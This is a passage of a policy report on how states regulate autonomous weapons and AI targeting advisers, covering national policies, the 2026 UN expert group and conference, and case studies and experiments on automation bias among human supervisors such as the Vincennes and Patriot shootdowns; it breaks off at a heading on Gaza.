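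The committee defines partly autonomous weapons as those to which commanders, after assessing the situation, assign tasks such as identifying, classifying and engaging targets within limits of time and space. Much of what the Pentagon calls autonomous falls into this permitted category. Horowitz's imagined bomber-hunting jet would probably count as partly autonomous in France. So the French ban mainly covers a weapon that few commanders would want, one that rewrites its orders. The committee's conditions for partly autonomous weapons, which include training and a responsible chain of command, are more relevant to what France will buy, but the committee only advises the minister.

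Germany argued for years about whether to arm its drones. The 2021 coalition agreement allowed armed drones to protect German soldiers abroad, but ruled out killings outside the law and rejected lethal autonomous weapons wholly beyond human control. In April 2022, committees of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved missiles for the Heron TP, a remotely piloted drone that Germany leases from Israel.

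A coalition agreement is a political bargain that lapses with the government that made it. Germany has a more durable safeguard in a 2005 law that generally requires the Bundestag's consent for armed missions abroad. Members can ask what a drone will do on a mission before they vote, but they cannot amend the government's request. British law gives Parliament no such vote. The debate was about drones that a crew flies by remote control, and it left open how far the crew may rely on software to identify what they are looking at.

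In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia argued that weapons are controlled through a "system of control" rather than by one person at one moment. The system begins with the law and the weapon's design, continues through testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the planning of each mission, and ends with a review afterwards. This is a realistic account of how armed forces work, and such a system catches faults that a person with a stop button never could, such as a sensor that nobody tested in rain. It also makes it easy for nobody to judge whether a particular target is lawful on the day, because people at each stage can do their own work properly and assume that someone at another stage has made that judgement. The paper describes Australian practice and does not require a person to approve a target.

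### Japan, India and China

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, according to how the AI could affect the equipment's destructive power. If the risk is high, they conduct a legal and policy review to check whether the project complies with international law and whether people will be properly involved. The ministry won't go ahead with a weapon that fails. Projects that pass go through a technical review, which covers matters such as whether operators can understand the system and whether humans remain responsible for it.

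Japan's guidelines give it a chance to reject a weapon early, before it has spent heavily on the weapon and promised it to the fleet. However, they cover only development, not how a captain should use the finished weapon.

In October 2024, India's Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Developers and evaluators can apply it to an AI adviser as easily as to a weapon. The principles don't include human control or accountability, so a targeting program could score well on all five even if no one has specified who must approve the target.

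China has called for a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without any human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A later Chinese paper called such weapons unacceptable and treated those that people can suspend at any time as acceptable.

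Almost nothing that a navy or air force plans to buy would have all five features. A drone that hunts for enemy ships by itself for a week falls outside the ban if it has a working off switch. Indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, with or without AI. China therefore gives up very little, and its position doesn't specify who would be accountable for the weapons it considers acceptable.

| Country | Form of the promise | AI advisers covered? | Who is responsible | Outside check |
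|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ministry policy and internal rules | Yes | A senior AI officer in each organisation; ministers for the riskiest projects | Questions and inquiries in Parliament |
| France | Minister's pledge and advisory opinion | Opinion is about weapons | The chain of command | None specified |
| Germany | Coalition agreement; law on missions abroad | Not specifically | Drone crew and commanders | Bundestag votes on missions |
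| Australia | Description of existing controls | Mainly weapons | Different people at each stage | None specified |
| Japan | Ministry guidelines for development | If part of the equipment | Ministry reviewers | None specified |
| India | Evaluation framework | Yes | No one named in the principles | None specified |
| China | Negotiating position | No | No one named | None |

### Declarations that states can sign

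The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia, but not China, Russia or India.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is useful mainly because it covers AI advisers as well as weapons. It says that senior officials should oversee any military AI with serious consequences, and that those who use or approve these systems should have enough training to understand their limits and guard against automation bias. It also says that states should define the systems' uses clearly, test them throughout their life, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

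Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own rules, so it required little new from the United States. The declaration isn't legally binding and sets up no inspections, and a state that ignores it faces only embarrassment. An early version also said that states should keep human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons. The final text omits this, which is a bad sign because the declaration depends mainly on its wording for its force.

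A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has tried to bring in more countries. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states including the United States and China agreed to a general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China declined.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, including Britain, France and Germany but not the United States or China. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and sharing information about national oversight. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting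 themselves while rivals don't.

That explains why a government would be reluctant to give up a weapon. It is a less convincing reason not to sign a non-binding text about testing and chains of command, because an air force gains nothing from an untested targeting program or from not knowing who is in charge of it. The number of signatures probably fell more because of relations between the governments than because of what they would have given up by signing.

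### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

States have pursued binding rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which they have banned blinding lasers and restricted mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and to do so "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The word "instrument" was deliberately vague and left open whether the result would be a treaty.

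Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group's 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). All the major military powers in the convention, including the United States, Russia and China, accepted the report.

States had never before agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described one as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called the definition in the latest draft workable and principled, and warned states not to narrow it.

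Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out how its members had understood the definition. The United Nations transcript of that session is the clearest public guide to that understanding. Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it is capable of doing. Some delegations had proposed defining the weapons by what they were designed to do or by their primary function, but the group didn't adopt this.

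Under the American directive, whether a combat jet counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how people intend to use its software. But under the group's definition, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft that could hunt for targets would be an autonomous weapon whatever its owners intended. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would probably be one too.

In den Bosch also dealt with groups of targets, a point on which Just Security had found the American definitions unclear. Under this reading, a weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific group it attacks, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon is autonomous. Horowitz's bomber-hunting jet therefore counts as autonomous. The reading doesn't cover what happens when the chosen formation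 scatters.

An AI adviser that only makes recommendations isn't covered, because it doesn't engage targets. The phrase "functionally integrated combination" might cover a network in which software ashore picks the target and a drone attacks it with no person in between. But states may argue about the word "identify". The chair had put it back into the December draft, and a few observers at a January consultation feared that it would narrow the definition, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). If a weapon has to do all three things to qualify, a state could claim that its weapon isn't autonomous because a separate system identified the target.

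### "Control and human judgment"

Earlier drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the British wording. In the final week, this became "control and human judgment". The new order looks odd because "human" now describes only the judgment. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

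Campaigners and the ICRC have long asked for "meaningful human control", and one event held beside the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The wording has moved away from "meaningful", as the title complains, but that word would have needed just as much explanation. The text should be judged on whether it says what a person must know and decide.

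The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the summary of the text that In den Bosch gave to a preparatory meeting a week later. The text requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. It also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, and calls for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Under that wording, an officer who sets a weapon's limits in the morning could claim to be exercising indirect control over what it does in the afternoon.

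Before Turkey joined the consensus, its delegate said that the words set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and don't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also wanted to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. It takes "must" in the text to refer only to each state's existing obligations. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this view the passage on weapons reviews requires less of Turkey than of Britain.

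The statement was unusually frank, and other governments may well read the text the same way without saying so. The elements aren't binding.

Consensus required a thinner text. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, in den Bosch, presented his revised draft on 3 September and explained that he had removed one much-disputed paragraph because of a verb. Some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair also thought it difficult to ensure that anyone does understand a weapon, so the draft asked states to ensure that it *can* be understood. This is a real concession, because a weapon could meet that standard with a manual nobody has read.

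More went on the last day. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France listed what was still missing:

- legal reviews of weapons that someone has modified
- limits on a system changing the parameters of its own mission
- technical standards for tests
- the practical side of accountability

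The first gap matters most for uncrewed jets and vessels, because their software will change every few months. Lawyers might approve a drone one year and never see the software it uses the next. The United States also described reviews of modified weapons as unfinished work, so there is some hope of agreement on this.

Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply judgment and control in practice. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report understated the progress made in the talks but gave states enough to start negotiating.

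### The arguments for and against a treaty

Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken that view, 66 of them parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. In November the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is most of the convention's membership, although it overstates firm support.

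Those states argue that the law of war, which puts duties on commanders and states, was written for people who choose their own targets. They fear that nobody will be held accountable when a machine makes the choice. Austria wants legal clarity so that countries don't each interpret the law in their own way, and says that the technology leaves no time to wait. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC have also pressed for binding rules. Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, repeated that call in August, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

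Russia says existing law already applies in full, and sees no convincing case for extra restrictions on weapons that, in its view, nobody has shown to be harmful. It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, and that each state should decide how people control them. The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants states to share how they apply the law in practice. India worries that rules could stigmatise new technology and hold back legitimate research, and points out that countries face different threats. Japan and South Korea stress the need to keep the major powers in the process.

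As Russia argues, and every state at the talks agrees, the law of war applies to these weapons. But it doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a target before sending a machine to find it. Two governments can accept the duty of distinction and still disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel may be ordered to sink any missile boat it meets over two weeks. Letting each state choose its own form of control would leave that disagreement unresolved, whereas a treaty could settle it by limiting the area, the time or the kinds of target.

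The argument about the major powers is harder to answer. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the countries building most of these weapons. But the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which its supporters agreed among themselves after leaving the consensus process, made the mines disreputable even in some countries that never joined. As the threat from Russia grew, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave. A treaty is harder to abandon than a policy paper, but governments can still withdraw from it.

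Checking compliance would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting drones wouldn't show how autonomous they are, because a software update can make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous. Any treaty would have to require states to keep records of which modes they had approved and used, and to show those records to someone else. Navies and air forces will resist that, because an enemy could use the records to learn how the weapons operate in combat.

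Even a strong treaty from these talks would cover only weapons that engage targets by themselves. A headquarters could still use software to pick hundreds of buildings a day as targets, as long as a person approved each one. Among the joint commitments, only the voluntary declarations address this use of software.

### The November conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates got round this by talking informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines.

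States agreed that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will not decide until the drafting is finished whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Supporters of a treaty did gain something from the word "elaborate", which is stronger than "discuss" because it requires the group to produce a text. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, and Panama had proposed cutting the meetings to five days if the group was only going to deliberate. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that several supporters softened their positions in the last hours because they feared going home with nothing. Another diplomat called the outcome "disappointing"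 but thought it "could have been much worse", according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, presented the outcome as proof that diplomacy still works in a divided world.

The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

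Leaving the legal form open lets opponents of a treaty join the drafting without giving up their objection, which is probably the only way to keep them in the talks. It also gives them two years to weaken the text and a second chance to block a treaty in 2028. Turkey had already said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Some observers and former officers therefore want states to prepare a process outside the convention, as happened with mines. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen the divisions.

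The US Air Force expects to choose the mission autonomy software for its first combat drones in 2027, so some of the hardest choices about human control may be built in before states finish drafting a text to adopt.

### Britain in Geneva and in Manchester

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries that resisted binding rules in November, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. These accounts come from unnamed officials, and Stanciuc's article reports them second-hand. But Britain's public statements fit them. In September, its delegate warmly welcomed the experts' text and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support". The delegate did not ask for a treaty or for negotiations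 on one, whereas Austria, Switzerland and South Africa did.

On 30 November, nine days after the conference ended, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the appeal under the title "We need to draw a line in the sand". Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

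The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Burnham was talking about AI in general, and a government can believe in human control while thinking that a treaty is the wrong way to secure it, especially one that Russia can veto. Britain may also have wanted to keep the United States in the talks. But a weapon that chooses whom to attack is about the clearest case of a machine acting without human control, and Britain had just had a chance to support binding rules for such weapons.

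If Burnham means control in the sense of the 2022 policy, setting a weapon's limits in advance can be enough, and "humans must always keep control" could be true of a drone boat that picks its own targets for a fortnight. The planned compact includes disclosure of incidents and independent checks, which the ministry's weapons policy lacks. If Britain applied both to its own armed forces, Parliament could learn how often an operator had to overrule an AI adviser, or how often a drone did something its operator hadn't expected. The government hasn't yet said whether the compact would cover military AI.

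## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

People who promise human control assume that the supervisor will notice when the machine is wrong. To do that, the supervisor needs enough time to check, information that doesn't come from the machine, and knowledge of when the machine tends to fail. The supervisor must also be free to refuse the machine's advice without fear of punishment for the delay.

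Suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes lets 10 through. The same reviewer, rushed and tired, might catch only 30 per cent and let 35 through. Either way, a government could truthfully say that a person had approved every recommendation that was followed.

More accurate software can make the reviewer less careful. Suppose the software makes 50 mistakes and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, so 10 get through. If an update cuts the mistakes to 20, but the reviewer grows complacent and catches only 30 per cent, 14 get through. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

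Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and reviewing the machine's recommendations doesn't catch the threats it misses. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery, a land-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and its tracking had become less accurate the longer it ran, according to a report by congressional auditors quoted in The Register (2004). The crew couldn't have discovered the problem by watching the screen more closely. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) adds that specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

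Three mistaken attacks on aircraft show what supervisors do when they have only minutes or seconds.

| Accident | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft climbing within a civil air route | An Iranian fighter was diving at the ship | 7 minutes from detection; under 1 minute for the captain's final decision | 290 people killed |
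| Patriot battery and RAF Tornado, 2003 | A missile heading for the battery | The same | About 1 minute | 2 aircrew killed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets without a reliable friendly identification | Cruise missiles were attacking | About 5 minutes for the whole episode | 1 jet lost, crew rescued |

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with fighters. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), found that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data on the airliner.

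The mistake began when a sailor briefly picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The signal never came back. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had pointed the equipment at the airfield, and it followed the airliner only if he moved the setting by hand. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the operations room disputed the label.

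Another sailor then reported repeatedly, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his own display should have shown it climbing steadily. The officer advising the captain passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" colleagues he had found reliable.

The captain, Will Rogers, was dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and relied on that officer. His large screens couldn't show altitude in real time. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off, partly because it wasn't emitting the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. He fired when it was about 10 miles away.

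Fogarty concluded that stress, along with "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data", may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives the computer a larger role. The computer had switched the airliner from its original track number, 4474, to a number from another ship, USS Sides, and given 4474 to an American jet. When Rogers asked about the airliner using its original number, the crew answered that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet. Unlike stress alone, the switch gives a concrete cause for the false report that the airliner was descending, but stress would help explain why nobody checked it.

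The captain of the Sides correctly judged that the contact was an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture than he had.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. But in 1988 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". The system supplied the altitude, from which a person could have inferred that the aircraft probably wasn't attacking.

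Senior officers disagreed about whether the right altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last false report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude alone would have decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered any warnings. If Crowe was right, a supervisor with accurate data might still have fired, because the data couldn't rule out an attack in the time available.

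### The Patriot batteries

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They challenged it electronically, got no reply, and fired, destroying a Royal Air Force Tornado that was coming in to land. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

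The battery's crew had almost no way to check the software's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers identity challenges, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery could send encrypted challenges but lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft also used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover models from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado fitted it.

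Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waited could have died if the original classification had been right.

According to FlightGlobal, the same crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had hit an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That success gave them another reason to trust the machine. The Army admitted in a briefing that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

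In April, Patriot operators shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of enemy missiles during the 30 days of major combat. Patriot crews shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 sorties, but the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

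With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, crews had reason to doubt a hostile symbol even from very accurate software. The Board found that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training so that they could exercise that control.

### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for another missile. Its two aviators ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser then fired at a second jet, whose pilot accelerated as the missile passed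 one or two plane lengths behind. The crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The ship's IFF equipment should have identified the jets as friendly, but it had failed several times during the deployment and wasn't working then. A missing friendly reply could have meant either an enemy or a fault, but the sailors on watch didn't know about these failures. The datalink for sharing aircraft positions was also unreliable, a radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

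People elsewhere realised that something was wrong, but the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the previous day's strike on Yemen, so its crew had little practice working with the people who could have corrected them. In its summary, published by Seawaves, the Navy also blames a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates didn't speak up firmly enough.

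Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They concluded that he could have found out about the faults and worked around them. But the Navy later found IFF software problems on other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. A captain has little chance of allowing for a fault that nobody has reported.

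Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. That is true of the Vincennes's screens and of the Patriot's broad missile criteria, which engineers had chosen long before. But the Army could still have loaded the missing IFF codes in Kuwait, and the Navy could have given the Gettysburg more time to train with the carrier.

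### Do doctrine and training help?

The American Army and Navy have taught their crews to treat similar automation differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, all then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can identify contacts automatically, recommend engagements or fire by themselves.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said training relied on rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot. This human approval added little, because the operator could identify the target no better than the software could.

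The Navy relies more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to have other aircraft look at a doubtful contact. If there was no time for that and no correct IFF reply, they had to assume the contact was an enemy.

The rule that a crew must treat a missing IFF reply as hostile when time runs short shows how hard it is to train people out of depending on a machine. Even a crew that knows IFF can fail must rely on it when a fault is most dangerous.

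Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's choices can strengthen or weaken automation bias, but that neither service's approach prevents accidents. Their comparison can't show which approach causes fewer accidents, because it covers only a few accidents in different wars and nobody has published how often each service's crews correctly overruled the machine. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it may describe a lesson from that accident rather than how the crew had trained. The comparison doesn't cover the Gettysburg shootdown, which happened a month after it was published.

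The accidents suggest that telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, is too crude, because the Vincennes crew needed to trust their altitude data more and the Patriot crews needed to trust the hostile symbol less. A better rule would name the check crews must make before firing, such as reading the altitude twice or asking the carrier whether its jets are landing.

### What experiments have measured

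Experiments can provide an error rate, which accidents can't because nobody investigates the thousands of occasions when a supervisor and a machine got it right. Most participants in these experiments, though, have never worked in an operations room. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. An academic journal published the paper in 2024.

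Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make a supervisor worse, which is a reason to test people after basic AI training to see whether it helped.

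In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

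The adjustment matters because people who are almost guessing have good reason to take advice, and the public got only 52 per cent of the practice identifications right, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials implies that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

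The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more likely to be right. If a supplier exaggerated its testing, officers who had learned to value testing might be easier to mislead.

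The study can't prove that military training made the cadets more careful, because they volunteered, knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did. It also didn't test whether people would notice a threat the adviser had missed.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from relying too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that automation had failed to flag. The experienced pilots may have stopped checking for problems because they had seen the automation work so often.

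Experts can also make too little use of good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found that this didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent evidence, although both can come from the same image. Maven's users also risk counting the same evidence twice.

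Explaining an AI's advice has helped people catch its mistakes less than designers hoped. In a 2023 experiment, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with help from an AI that the researchers had sometimes made biased. The biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that making people check the answer for themselves works better, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

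There appears to be no public experiment in which officers check a language model's targeting advice against the original intelligence reports. This gap is serious because Maven has already included a language model. Such a model can also write a fluent justification for a wrong answer, which may be more persuasive than a highlighted X-ray.

### Would people do better alone?

A flawed AI adviser may still be better than none. Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021), both retired US Navy captains, argue in *Algorithms of Armageddon* that war often moves too fast for the brain to make the right decision. They think AI can help people decide faster and with fewer mistakes.

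The Vincennes accident supports the case for advisers that make it easier for a person to check the evidence. The crew had the correct altitude and failed to use it. Even simple software could have compared the reports of a descent with the radar record and displayed "climbing" in large letters beside the contact. Crowe recommended a similar display, asking engineers to look at ways to show on the main screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

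An adviser can also reduce the total number of errors. Suppose officers working alone would get 150 of 1,000 decisions wrong. With the adviser from the earlier example, even the tired reviewer who catches only 30 per cent of its mistakes lets through 35, so requiring officers to work unaided would cause 115 more errors. In the Air Force's DASH 3 planning experiment, people working alone did far worse than the best software, though the conditions were hard on them.

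However, an adviser that lowers the error rate can still increase the total number of mistakes if it leads the force to make more decisions. If the force makes 5,000 decisions instead of 1,000, the same tired reviewer lets through 175 mistakes, more than the 150 that unaided officers would have made in 1,000 decisions. The error rate has fallen from 15 per cent to 3.5 per cent, but more people may die by mistake. Supporters of AI advisers tend to quote speed and error rates, but civilians in the area being bombed have more reason to care about the total number of mistakes.

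The example also assumes that the reviewer can spot mistakes. If the reviewer and the software rely on the same faulty IFF reply, even a careful reviewer could catch almost none of the resulting mistakes.

### What data would decide it?

To compare the two positions, a military would need to run the same simulated battles with people alone, software alone, and people using the software. The organisers would have to know the true identity of every contact so that they could count wrong attacks, missed threats and good recommendations that people rejected. They should report totals as well as rates, and vary the time available, the workload and the share of contacts that are hostile. If people using the software made more mistakes than the software alone, their supervision would be harmful. If they made fewer, the organisers could measure how much of the benefit disappeared under pressure.

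Records from real operations would show whether the results held outside the laboratory. Useful records would include how long each reviewer spent, what other evidence they opened, how often they refused a recommendation and whether each refusal turned out to be right. A low refusal rate alone could mean either excellent software or an inattentive reviewer.

Rare mistakes are hard to measure directly. To be 95 per cent confident that a system shoots at friendly aircraft less than once in 20,000 sorties, testers would need to see about 60,000 sorties without a mistake. Testing the supervisors is much easier, because the testers can plant the mistakes themselves. Airport security services already test their screeners this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. A navy could add false hostile labels to its routine simulator training without telling the crews which labels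 were false. A hundred false labels would be plenty to distinguish a crew that catches 80 per cent of them from one that catches 30 per cent.

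## How did human oversight hold up in the air campaigns over Gaza and Iran?

Israel's bombing of Gaza from October 2023 and the American and Israeli bombing of Iran from February 2026 both relied on AI advisers. In each campaign, a person formally approved every strike. Neither military has published how long approvers spent on a target or how often they rejected one. Much of the evidence comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the governments dispute some of it.

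### The Gospel

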